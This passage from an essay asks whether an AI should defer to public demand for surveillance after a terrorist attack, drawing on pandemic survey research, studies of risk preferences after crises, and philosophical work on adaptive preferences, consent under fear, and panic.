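Alsan and colleagues do not try to separate changes in R from changes in c, and leave this to future work. Their data would make it difficult, because the weekly survey asked how worried people were, and worry combines an estimate of the danger with a feeling about it. The experiment may also have changed both R and c. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so explaining it should raise R and make it more accurate. But the respondents also saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, which may have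 frightened them into accepting controls at a level of risk they would previously have tolerated without them.

Whatever effect the photographs had, better information increased the demand for restrictions in this experiment. An AI would have been wrong in the spring of 2020 to expect the facts to calm people down.

Alsan and colleagues came closer to measuring the threshold with one question. They asked people to imagine 100 compatriots who would otherwise die of COVID-19, and to say how many a policy would have to save before they would support it. For letting the government track everyone's phone location and contacts, the control group's average answer was 55. A one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity lowered it by about 14, to 41.

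A change in beliefs could also produce this apparent fall in the threshold. Suppose a man will accept phone tracking if it saves at least 5,500 lives. If he expects 10,000 deaths without it, he will answer 55 in every 100. If he comes to expect 13,400 deaths, his answer will fall to 41, even though he still requires the same number of lives saved. Alsan and colleagues later tried a version of the question that fixed the total number of deaths, and answers to it correlated strongly (0.76) with answers to the original. This suggests that expected deaths are not the main influence on people's answers, but the experiment itself used the original version, which left the total open.

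According to *Trading rights for health security during the pandemic*, the American Economic Association's summary of the research, willingness to give up rights dropped significantly in many countries after about four months. By mid-June 2020 it had fallen by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation, while cases and worry also fell. If the pandemic had permanently lowered people's thresholds, willingness would probably have stayed high after the worry eased. But thresholds could still have fallen in March and recovered by June. The delayed rise in support for restrictions after the London bombings also suggests that R is not the only thing that changes.

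Another experiment by the same team suggests that information can change the threshold as well as beliefs about risk. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of their 8,206 respondents in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those respondents became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long term. The information was about the harm done by the controls, so it probably raised c by changing people's beliefs, much as the minister in the scanning example lowered it. It did not increase their support for democratic procedures in general.

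### Disadvantaged people were less willing

Alsan and colleagues found that poorer people were less willing than richer people to sacrifice their rights, contrary to the common suspicion that people with little power learn to accept control. People in the bottom quarter of the income distribution were 14 percentage points less willing than people in the top quarter. People without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Over the course of the pandemic, people with below-average incomes were clearly more reluctant in every country in the weekly survey except Spain.

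These gaps remained when Alsan and colleagues compared people with similar levels of worry, so differences in worry do not explain them. In the model's terms, disadvantaged people had higher thresholds, perhaps because they expect the authorities to use new powers against them. Alsan and colleagues connect Black Americans' reluctance to their long struggle for equal rights, and note that they have few other routes to political influence, such as lobbying or donations. Poorer people may also have had more to lose from lockdowns, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Black Americans were also less willing to relax privacy protections, which does not reduce anyone's pay.

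As health worries rose, poorer people and non-graduates gave answers closer to those of richer people and graduates. Similarly, in London in 2005, support for restricting privacy rose only among people without a degree. But the gap between Black and white Americans was wider among people who were more worried.

These findings count against a rule that discounts people's views on surveillance because they are poor. Here, such a rule would mostly have reduced the weight given to people who were more reluctant to be controlled. But the findings do not refute the idea that severe deprivation makes people accept control. Most of the poorer respondents were still willing to give up some rights, and online surveys reach few of the very poorest people, who are the most likely to have stopped expecting anything better.

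The evidence about past repression points the same way but is more limited. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were substantially less willing to sacrifice their rights than other South Koreans. In Germany, people born in the communist East became less willing to do so than West Germans as the pandemic went on. In their 2020 working paper, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues stated as a general finding that people with experience of communist regimes were less willing to give up rights. This claim is not in the published abstract, and a footnote cites a study by Katrin Schmelz in which support for measures such as contact tracing fell less among former East Germans than among other Germans.

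People in China, who live under a communist government now, gave very different answers and had the highest willingness of any country. Some of them may not have felt free to answer differently. The researchers left some questions about democracy out of the Chinese survey because they were too sensitive.

### Crashes and the memory of them

The pandemic surveys lasted less than a year, so they cannot show whether a crisis changes people for life. Economists have studied that question mainly by looking at whether people who lived through an economic crash avoid financial risk afterwards.

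The best-known evidence comes from *Depression Babies*, in which Malmendier and Nagel used American household surveys from 1964 to 2007. They calculated the stock-market returns each household had lived through since its head was born, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent and distant years. Households that had experienced lower returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks. Recent years mattered most, but returns from decades earlier still had some influence.

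American stocks lost about 36 per cent after inflation in 2008. Malmendier and Nagel predicted from their estimates that the crash would reduce stock ownership among 30-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20 per cent, and among 60-year-olds by about 3 points. The year 2008 makes up 6.7 per cent of the weighted lifetime experience of someone aged 30 in 2009. That share falls to 3.8 per cent by the age of 40 and 1.7 per cent by 60, so most of the predicted effect disappears within 30 years.

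Even such a long-lasting effect on behaviour may again come from beliefs. Malmendier and Nagel do not try to separate beliefs from preferences. According to the published version of *Depression Babies*, people who had experienced poor stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns. They avoided stocks but not bonds, while people who had experienced poor bond returns avoided bonds. A general dislike of risk should have put either group off both. It seems more likely that each group had drawn a lesson about one kind of investment and given too much weight to the years they had lived through.

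If people learn about terrorism in the same way, a generation that grew up with attacks could overestimate the danger for decades without valuing privacy any less. So an AI should not assume that a demand reflects people's values just because it has lasted.

People also draw different lessons from economic experience. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that West Germans who had lived through stronger economic growth were more likely to own stocks. The pattern did not hold for people who had grown up in communist East Germany.

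*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) provides better evidence for a change in preferences. The researchers surveyed the same Italian bank's clients before and after the 2008 crisis and found that they had become substantially more averse to risk. Losses of wealth or expected income did not account for the change, and the researchers suspected fear. An earlier version of the paper reports a laboratory test in which people who had just watched a horror film valued a gamble 27 per cent lower than people who had not. A horror film contains no information about gambles, so this looks like an effect of fear itself. But the test measured choices only minutes after the film, so it is weak evidence of how people would choose a year later.

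### Violence and disaster

Research on violence, which might seem more relevant to surveillance than research on the stock market, has produced conflicting results. In Kenya, violence after an election interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, and *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* reports that risk aversion rose sharply. Other researchers have found people more willing to take risks after Hurricane Katrina and after the civil war in Burundi, and less willing after natural disasters in Indonesia and Thailand. The effect of Katrina seemed to fade within a year, whereas researchers in the Indonesian study found effects up to nine years later. People who stay in a dangerous place may differ from those who leave, which could explain some of the disagreement.

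In *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues looked for lasting effects in Afghanistan. In December 2010, their interviewers asked people to make imaginary choices about money. In one list, people chose between a certain 150 Afghanis, about a day's wage, and some chance of winning 450. In the other, they chose between an even chance of 150 or 450 and some chance of winning 450. Standard economic theory implies that people should value the 150 equally in both lists, but the Afghans valued it much more when it was certain. The difference, which the researchers call the certainty premium, was worth an extra 37 per cent chance of winning 450.

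Before making these choices, a randomly chosen third of the respondents described something that had frightened them in the past year, and the rest described a happy or an ordinary event. Callen and colleagues then used military records to identify who lived in neighbourhoods where insurgents had carried out attacks. Neither living near an attack nor recalling a fear had a measurable effect on the certainty premium on its own, but the premium was about 6 percentage points higher among people who lived near an attack and had recalled a fear. They conclude that violence had changed how people responded to reminders, and "not their risk preferences, per se".

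If that is right, a shock could change preferences in a way that recurs, a possibility left out of the dispute over whether such changes are temporary or permanent. Someone might be back to normal a year after an attack and still demand surveillance whenever the news reminds her of it. Her answers to a poll would then depend on that week's news as well as her views.

*Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion* (Vieider, 2016) gives a reason to doubt the measurement of the certainty premium in Afghanistan. Respondents saw two lists of ten rows, with the chance of winning 450 rising from 10 to 100 per cent, and chose the row in each at which they would switch to the gamble. The value of 150 is calculated differently for each list, so someone who carelessly picks the 60 per cent row in both appears to value it at 0.6 when it is certain and 0.2 when it is not. This produces a certainty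 premium of 40 points even though the answers reflect no preference. In the main analysis, 63 per cent of people switched at the same row in both lists. Vieider found a similar premium among villagers in India with the original lists, but it reversed with a new list designed so that random answers would push the result the other way.

Vieider did not retest the effect of violence, so the Afghan result could still be correct. Callen and colleagues found the same pattern among respondents who chose different rows, and people who had recalled a fear or lived near an attack were no more likely than others to give answers that made no sense. But if frightening memories made people choose somewhat more randomly, the premium would rise without any change in what they wanted. Vieider also cites research by Chuang and Schechter that questions whether a person's measured risk preferences are stable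 from year to year. An unstable measure makes it hard to show that a disaster has changed anyone permanently.

An AI could not infer whether people wanted more surveillance even from a lasting rise in their risk aversion. A cautious person might want protection from an attack or from a government that reads everyone's messages, and the South Koreans whose families had fled the North seem to have been more afraid of the government.

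## What makes a preference adaptive

People's new values shouldn't count for less just because an attack led to them. People's values also change when they have children, fall ill or move abroad, and few people think a new parent's caution matters less because having a child caused it. Anyone who wants to discount a changed preference has to explain what is wrong with the new preference or with how it formed. Philosophers have debated this for more than forty years as the problem of adaptive preferences, usually with poor and oppressed people in mind. They disagree about what makes these preferences faulty, and some doubt that they are.

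### A process the fox does not notice

The social theorist Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), taking his main example from the fable of the fox. The title chapter opens with a problem for utilitarians, who would judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If somebody shuts the fox out of the vineyard, a utilitarian has to count this as no loss, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he will never get them, so his exclusion produced the preference that seems to excuse it. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton considers the extreme case. If people's wants adapted to everything, any policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians could no longer recommend one over another.

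Elster thinks adaptive preferences are faulty because of how they form. It is painful for the fox to want something he can't get, and a mechanism working "behind his back" relieves the pain by removing the want. A Stoic or a Buddhist might also end up wanting only what he can get, but through what Elster calls "character planning", in which he knows what he can't have and deliberately trains himself to stop wanting it. Elster also thinks that people who adapt without noticing tend to give up more than their circumstances require.

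The two are hard to distinguish. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that the fault cannot simply be that the process is unconscious, because hardly anyone consciously decides to become hungry or sleepy. The fault also cannot be that the fox lacks a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer. Colburn borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants all her desires to be obedient and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her higher-order preference has shaped what she wants, and this seems to make her less free.

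Colburn argues that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person could not be aware of the true explanation of the preference. A fox who admitted to himself that he called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them would find it hard to go on believing they were sour. The Buddhist, however, can give the true explanation of his wants and keep them. This distinction is clearer than Elster's. Someone who says "I want this because the bombing scared me", and goes on wanting it, is not hiding the explanation from herself, so her preference is not adaptive in Colburn's sense.

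### Learning to want little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned with measurement. A government that asks poor people whether they are satisfied will get positive answers from those who have stopped expecting anything. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his example of a person who is undernourished, unsheltered and ill but still scores high on happiness, having learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". That may not be irrational, since someone who cannot escape hunger gains little by brooding on it, but Sen argues that such satisfaction is bad evidence of how a person's life is going. The capability approach, which he founded, therefore measures what people are able to do and be.

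How often people adapt in this way is uncertain. Tania Burchardt used a survey that followed British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark's 2009 review of evidence from development studies found only limited support for the idea that the poor adapt. Robeyns concludes that researchers should take adaptation seriously without assuming it is everywhere.

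Sen's argument shows that a satisfied person may be badly off, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which preferences are faulty. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum provides one with her list of central capabilities, such as living a life of normal length, being safe from physical violence and being able to play. On her view, people have adaptive preferences when they don't want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unthinking habit has deformed their wants.

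Nussbaum's best-known case is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Nussbaum describes women like Vasanti as finding the abuse painful and bad, but "part of women's lot in life". Sen would treat Vasanti's resignation as a reason not to take her word that things were tolerable. Nussbaum adds that the preference itself is defective, because Vasanti has come to accept the loss of something on Nussbaum's list of what every human life should include. That verdict holds only if the list is right and Nussbaum understood what Vasanti wanted.

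### A fault in well-being

Serene Khader, in her 2011 book on adaptive preferences, tries to get by with a much vaguer idea of a good life, which she hopes people in different cultures can share. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition. A preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
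3. We believe people might be persuaded to change it if they examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, uses an example that goes back to Khader's reports. A young woman grows up in a conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to do the same, and prefers it. Khader would say that this preference is bad for the woman because it leaves her malnourished. Khader need not say that the woman is irrational or unaware of her reasons. Khader even avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray such women as mere victims of their surroundings.

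Elsewhere in the book, Khader replaces the third condition with the requirement that the person would not have formed the preference in better conditions. This can change which preferences count as adaptive. A woman of seventy might never have learned to starve herself if she had grown up somewhere else, but be impossible to persuade now. Her preference would be adaptive under the new requirement but not under the original one.

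Khader denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. She argues that people who have them fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of their lives, and often resist their oppression in others. An aid worker who treats a woman's wants as not her own will therefore miss what she is already fighting for. A reviewer objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what people are like from premises about how aid workers ought to treat them. This is fair, because a woman could lack autonomy even if it were disrespectful or useless to tell her so. Khader's observation that the failure is selective is better evidence for her view, since it concerns the women themselves.

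She also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that a person likes her situation when she is only making the best of it. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

### Bargains among bad options

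In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), H. E. Baber argues that Nussbaum and many others have made the first of those mistakes, and that most supposed adaptive preferences are sensible bargains. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose. A person prefers x to y if she would choose x after careful thought with all the relevant information, whether or not she longs for it. A dieter who has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter no longer craves cheese, but she still prefers it because she would eat it if it had no effect on her weight.

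Baber reconstructs Vasanti's preferences, from best to worst, as follows:

1. A home and no beatings
2. A home and occasional beatings
3. No home and no beatings

Vasanti believed, with good reason, that she could not have the first, so she settled for the second. She was wrong. Her family took her back, against custom, and she left her husband. Her ranking of the options had not changed. Baber gives the same explanation for Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, who hauled bricks at a kiln for less than men earned and never complained. She had seen how things went for women like her and decided not to waste her energy.

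Baber is equally suspicious of what people tell pollsters. In 2003, 44 per cent of Nigerian women said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife, but by 2013 only 21 per cent did. In Benin the figure fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were describing the local rules rather than endorsing them, and that education had since taught others that different rules were possible. The polls cannot confirm this, because the same fall would have occurred if women had really approved of beatings and then changed their minds. But Baber's suggestion is a useful warning about surveys on surveillance, where people who answer "acceptable" could mean "good" or merely "normal".

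Baber accepts that some preferences do change, and gives an example involving a sudden shock. In 1973 a bank robber in Stockholm held several employees hostage in the vault. They grew attached to him and his accomplice, and one hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the two men. She later said that your values and morals change in some way in such a situation. Unlike Vasanti, who seized a better option when it appeared, the hostages did not jump at the chance to escape, which Baber takes as the sign of a real change.

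Baber's reading fits Nussbaum's cases better than Nussbaum's own, because the women in them took better options once they learned these were available. But it depends heavily on Baber's definition of preference. If a person's true preferences are those she would have with full information, including information about other moral codes, then Baber can attribute almost any acceptance of hardship to ignorance. She allows that some women might know everything relevant and still choose subordination. It is hard to see how a woman who lacked that knowledge could show that she would make the same choice if she had it.

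### Whether adaptation matters at all

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling.

One of Enoch's examples shows why someone might think so. A teenager wants above all to compose great music but does not have the talent. She is decent at philosophy, so she becomes a philosopher, and in time she comes to prefer philosophy even to music. Her wants have adapted as thoroughly as the fox's, yet few people would pity her or try to change her back. If adaptation does her no harm, something else must be wrong in the case of the woman who starves herself, perhaps the hunger or the unfairness of the custom. Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), similarly argues that many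 adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, defends the narrower claim that some adaptive preferences involve a specific error in reasoning, in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox would make this error if he kept saying he wanted good food but had begun to use "good food" to mean food he could reach.

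Enoch offers another diagnosis, but first sets aside cases that only look adaptive. If the teenager had always ranked composer first, philosopher second and lawyer third, she could choose philosophy over law without changing her mind. Her preference is adaptive only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer. Giving something up after learning what it takes to get it doesn't count as adaptive either. A fox who learns that reaching the grapes requires a dangerous climb may give them up and still believe they are sweet.

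In the cases that remain, Enoch suspects that people have changed their preferences for the wrong kind of reason. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even. The money gives you a reason to believe it, but it is not evidence that it is true. Likewise, the misery of longing for an impossible career gives the teenager a reason to stop wanting to be a composer, but it is not evidence that philosophy is a better life than music. Enoch applies the same distinction to fear. Danger is the right kind of reason to fear something, while a reward for being afraid would be the wrong kind.

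He calls such preferences irrational in one respect but accepts that having them may be wise. He also acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether all such reasons are of the wrong kind. More importantly for deference, he argues that a preference can rest on a bad reason and still be the person's own. For example, if the teenager has talked herself out of music and tells you to take her instruments, taking them is not theft.

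### How a preference arose, or what it is for

Philosophers have mostly given two kinds of explanation for what makes a preference less a person's own, if having a bad reason for it does not.

Procedural accounts judge a preference by how the person formed it, or by whether it would survive her reflection, regardless of what she prefers. In the best-known account, Harry Frankfurt's, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly. Friedman, whose example of the dishes Colburn borrowed, also defends a procedural account. She argues that a woman who stays with an abusive husband could be autonomous if she has thought critically about staying and rejected the alternatives. Sarah Buss requires even less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats people as autonomous unless an affliction, such as intense fear, seriously distorts their reasoning.

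On substantive accounts, whether a preference is autonomous depends at least partly on its content. On strong versions, nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave, however long they have thought about it. Weak versions don't directly rule out any preference, but they require the person to have attitudes such as self-respect, which someone who wanted to be a slave would probably lack.

The two approaches disagree about a character whom the philosopher Thomas Hill called the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career, and tends not to form interests of her own. When she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems to have no doubts about this, so on Frankfurt's account she appears autonomous. Many feminist philosophers find that hard to believe. But the procedural account also protects people from having their preferences dismissed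 just because someone disapproves of them. An AI using a strong substantive account would need a view about how much surveillance a person may reasonably want, and it would judge the public by that view.

Elster and Colburn judge whether a preference is adaptive by how it was formed. Nussbaum and Khader also consider what the person has come to want, though Khader treats adaptiveness as a matter of well-being rather than autonomy.

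Enoch rejects both approaches. He challenges procedural accounts by imagining that the woman who starves herself endorses her choice completely. He thinks this makes her less autonomous, because the oppression has gone deeper. He also argues, against substantive accounts, that almost any preference could be autonomous in the right setting. In a society without the custom, a woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love. And if somebody used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the good one would still not be hers.

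### Injustice and consent

Enoch's alternative is to judge the history of a preference morally. He argues that a preference is not fully a person's own if an injustice against her helped shape it. The fox who cannot jump high enough to reach the grapes has suffered no injustice. But if the fox had a right to grapes within his reach and Aesop moved them away, the fox's new dislike of grapes would not be autonomous. The more serious the injustice and the more it contributed to the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

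A preference can be linked to an injustice without being adaptive. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years and he comes to love playing it. If he still loves it after his release, that love is his own, because the wrongness of the kidnapping had nothing to do with it. People can also make a preference their own even if injustice tainted it, perhaps by understanding how they came to have it and then endorsing it. And when hardship is nobody's fault, a person who has come to settle for very little may be fully autonomous, provided she does not wish she wanted more.

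One difficulty is that people disagree about what is unjust. On a demanding theory of justice, hardly any of our preferences would be fully our own. Enoch accepts this and calls it sad but not implausible. That may be tolerable in a theory of autonomy, but it would be awkward in a rule for discounting preferences, because almost nobody's views would get full weight.

Enoch is interested in adaptive preferences because of their bearing on consent, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. He explains that power by the value of autonomy, which he divides into nonalienation, or living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, or having the last word about one's own life. If injustice has shaped the preference behind someone's consent, respecting the consent no longer serves her nonalienation, so it may not excuse what others do to her. But anyone who overrides her still violates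 her sovereignty. Enoch stresses that a preference's unjust history is never in itself a reason to interfere. It removes one objection to interfering, but others remain, including the difficulty of knowing what shaped someone's preferences.

Consent is also relative to the options available. A woman in a polygamous community might agree to become a man's third wife because her only alternative is to stay single. She has chosen the marriage over being single, but she has not consented to a society that offers her nothing else. Similarly, a voter who accepts message scanning over more bombings has not agreed that those should be the only two choices.

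### What to look for in the 16 new supporters

The philosophers would look for quite different things before calling the demand of the invented country's new supporters adaptive.

| Philosopher | What he or she would need to find |
|---|---|
| Elster | The supporters gave up wanting privacy because they thought it was out of reach, through a process they did not notice and which relieved their frustration |
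| Colburn | The true explanation of their support is one they could not be aware of |
| Sen | They are content to be scanned only because they have learned to expect no better |
| Nussbaum | They no longer want something on the list of central capabilities, because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or habit |
| Khader | Being scanned is inconsistent with their basic flourishing, they formed the wish in bad conditions, and they might be persuaded to drop it |
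| Baber | Fully informed, they would choose scanning even if they could be just as safe without it |
| Enoch | They would now choose scanning over equally safe privacy because they think such privacy is impossible, and not because of anything they have learned about either |

Dorsey is not in the table because he thinks calling the demand adaptive would not settle anything. He would ask what else, if anything, was wrong with it.

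The three polls did not record whether the new supporters would still want scanning if they could be equally safe without it, and much depends on the answer. A woman who would not want it is in Vasanti's position. She dislikes having the government read her messages, but she dislikes bombs more and believes she must choose between privacy and safety. Nussbaum would have trouble faulting her, because the list of central capabilities includes both security against violent assault and freedom from unwarranted search.

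Khader also requires that an adaptive preference harm the flourishing of the person who has it, but most supporters of the law will never be detained. The worst harm falls on innocent people whom the AI flags and the police detain. A wish to have other people locked up may be unjust without being adaptive. The later fall in support suggests that some supporters could be persuaded to change their minds, but being open to persuasion is only one of Khader's three conditions.

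The 16 wanted exactly the same thing as the 40 people who supported the law before the attack. A strong substantive account depends only on the content of a preference, so it would disqualify both groups or neither. Only an account that depends on how people came to their views can treat the two groups differently.

Enoch does consider this, but his account could treat equally frightened people differently. The bombers wronged the people they injured and the families of those they killed. It is less clear that they wronged a supporter in a distant town who watched the news, and if an epidemic had produced the same demand, perhaps nobody would have been wronged. But if a minister had lied to the public about the danger, Enoch could say that all the supporters who believed the lie had suffered an injustice, including those far from the attack.

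## Whether fear and trauma distort preferences as deprivation does

Most of the people in the philosophers' examples ask for too little. One woman goes hungry so that her husband can overeat, and Vasanti put up with beatings for years. The 16 new supporters of the scanning law, by contrast, want extra protection, and they will give up their own privacy and everybody else's to get it.

Deprivation and fear differ in who is likely to suffer if an AI defers. An AI that accepts what a deprived woman says she wants may leave her with less than she needs. Deferring to a frightened majority gives the majority what it wants, but the police may detain someone else as a result.

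Fear also differs psychologically from deprivation. Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, but a frightened citizen may value her privacy as much as ever and give it up because safety now seems more urgent.

Fear can also be a sensible response to the facts. Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when it matches its object, as fear does at the edge of a cliff. People can learn something about the danger they are in from a bombing, while the fox can't learn how the grapes taste from his frustration. Enoch's complaint that adaptive preferences rest on the wrong kind of reason therefore doesn't apply to fear in general.

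A fitting fear can still be too strong. The London bombings of 2005 killed 52 people in a city of about 7.5 million. If terrorists killed that many every year, a Londoner's annual chance of dying in an attack would be about 1 in 140,000. A danger of that size warrants some fear, but perhaps not enough to justify reading everyone's messages.

### Hobbes on promises made in fear

Thomas Hobbes thought that even terror does not invalidate consent. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid the ship will sink does so willingly, since he could have refused. Hobbes thought that someone who promises an enemy a ransom in return for his life has also consented, and has to pay unless some law releases him.

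Hobbes's theory of government required agreements made out of fear to be binding. He believed that people set up a state because they fear one another, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear cancelled agreements, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey. Similarly, an AI that discounted every preference formed in fear would have to discount the wish for fire brigades and vaccines, which people also want out of fear.

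Courts release people from promises made under duress because the law objects to the threat rather than the fear. A patient who agrees to an operation because he is afraid of dying still owes the surgeon her fee, since she did not cause his illness. The difficult cases involve people who take advantage of a danger they did not create. In a 1903 English case, the master of a tug offered a ship in distress "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master accepted, and the court later cut the payment to £200.

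After a terrorist attack, the government offers protection from a threat that the terrorists created. It may ask only for the powers it needs, or it may exploit the attack to obtain powers it had wanted for years. So an AI has better reason to examine what the public is being asked to accept, and who proposed it, than to discount the public's wishes merely because people are afraid.

Hobbes's argument gives only limited support for deference. The man on the ship throws away his own goods, but the supporters of the scanning law are also giving away the privacy of the 44 per cent who do not support it. Even Hobbes held that nobody can sign away the right to defend himself against force, so he would not have expected the people the AI flags to submit without resistance.

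### Attending to the harm and ignoring the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that people feeling strong emotions such as fear concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He introduced this idea in a longer essay, *Probability Neglect* (2002), which opens with Americans giving up air travel and buying gas masks after 11 September. Experiments have found the same pattern with other dangers. When researchers vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay about as much to remove a small risk as one ten times larger.

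Probability neglect would make it harder to tell a change of belief from a change of values. In the model of risk and threshold, a woman who still accepts scanning after learning that the risk is lower than she thought seems to have lowered her threshold, but she may instead have stopped considering the probability. An adviser could ask her about a much smaller risk, such as 1 in 10,000. If she cares less about privacy than she used to, some risk should still be too small to justify scanning, whereas if she is neglecting probability, her answer will hardly change.

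Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* holds that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits outweigh the costs. It counts public fear as a harm in itself, with further harms when frightened people change how they live. That could be an argument for scanning messages even if the scanning caught no terrorists, provided that it calmed people. It would be a poor argument if something less intrusive calmed them just as well, or if the scanning caused more fear among the people the AI wrongly flagged than it relieved in everyone else.

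It is also debatable whether strong reactions to terrorism are an error. *Terrorism as Coalitional Predation* explains them as evolved precautions against violence by hostile groups, which is rare but can be disastrous. Terrorists, unlike household hazards, can also adapt and try again, so the number of people they have killed so far may be a poor guide to the danger. These points make it harder to dismiss people's reactions by comparing deaths from terrorism with deaths from household accidents, though they don't show that people judge the size of the risk correctly.

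### Posner and Vermeule's defence of frightened governments

In their 2003 article *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea that emergencies make governments systematically overvalue security. They argue against two theories popular with civil libertarians: the panic theory, that frightened people support unwise and excessive policies, and the ratchet theory, that the executive gains power in each emergency and never gives all of it back.

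They developed the argument in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), excerpted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium*. They argue that a well-run government already makes the best available trade-off between security and liberty before an emergency. If the danger grows, security becomes worth more, and the government should give up some liberty to get more of it. When the danger passes, it should restore that liberty. They also argue that fear can improve these decisions by motivating people to overcome inertia, and that if fear does distort them, handing the decision to judges won't help, because judges can panic too and know less about the threat.

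Posner and Vermeule also object in *Accommodating Emergencies* that the panic theory assumes panicking people can step back from their own fear and restrain it. In a 2004 reply to one of their critics, they add that support for security at a moderate cost to civil liberties may simply reflect a recalculation of costs and benefits. The woman who changes her mind about scanning because she has raised her estimate of the risk would be making such a recalculation.

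Much of this is a persuasive warning against assuming that frightened people are wrong. But Posner and Vermeule's main question is whether judges should overrule the executive, and a preference can be distorted even if no judge is fit to correct it. Their point about panicking judges also applies less to an AI, which could use the same estimate of risk before and after an attack. That estimate would still have to be reliable, and a government might be the only source of the secret intelligence needed to make it.

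### Panics about government

In *Libertarian Panics*, Vermeule (2005) further objects that panic can just as easily turn people against security measures, because the biases and herd behaviour that produce panics about terrorism also produce irrational panics about government power. He thought the "hysterical" reaction in the United States to small legal changes after 11 September might be such a panic. He even suggests that diagnosing a panic about security can be a symptom of a panic about government, though civil libertarians could reply that his own diagnosis is a symptom of panic about security.

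Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, borrows Elster's distinction between prudential fear, a heightened caution compatible with reasoning well about a threat, and visceral fear, an intense emotion that bypasses reason. He denies that even visceral fear pushes politics in one direction. Part of his evidence comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people hold more tightly to their existing view of the world. In one experiment, thinking about their own deaths made conservatives dislike people unlike themselves more, but made liberals dislike them less. In another, it increased support for the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001, among conservatives but not among liberals. This evidence is fairly weak, because Vermeule calls the results ambiguous and a large replication project, Many Labs 4, later failed to reproduce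 one of the theory's classic findings.

His better evidence comes from legislatures. The Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review. The Patriot Act allowed seven days of detention and gave detainees a right to go to court. Republicans in the House of Representatives insisted that some of the most controversial powers expire after a few years, and the White House gave in because it was in a hurry. In Britain, four months after the London bombings, Tony Blair asked Parliament to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and members of his own party helped defeat the proposal.

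But Parliament then doubled the time the police could hold someone, from 14 days to 28. Vermeule compares the new powers with what the government had asked for, and by that measure Parliament resisted the government's request. Compared with the old law, it expanded police powers. He acknowledges that much depends on the choice of baseline, and neither comparison shows how many days a calm legislature would have allowed.

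Libertarian panics are still a problem for any rule that discounts fear. If newspapers revealed that the police had been reading journalists' messages, support for scanning might fall by 16 points in a month. An AI that discounted the shift after the attack but accepted the one after the scandal would be taking sides.

### The critics

Ni Aolain, in *Terror Conflated?*, a review of *Terror in the Balance*, accuses Posner and Vermeule of relying too much on American history. She agrees that governments have to balance liberty against security, but thinks that in a crisis the public and its leaders are unlikely to judge the risks accurately, even with the best intentions. She thinks their mistakes are more likely to favour security than liberty. She also argues that officials who have long wanted more power use the emergency to ask for it again, and that the measures they get are rarely temporary.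 One of her examples is the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which Britain exported to its colonies and which had a lasting effect on how Britain itself is governed.

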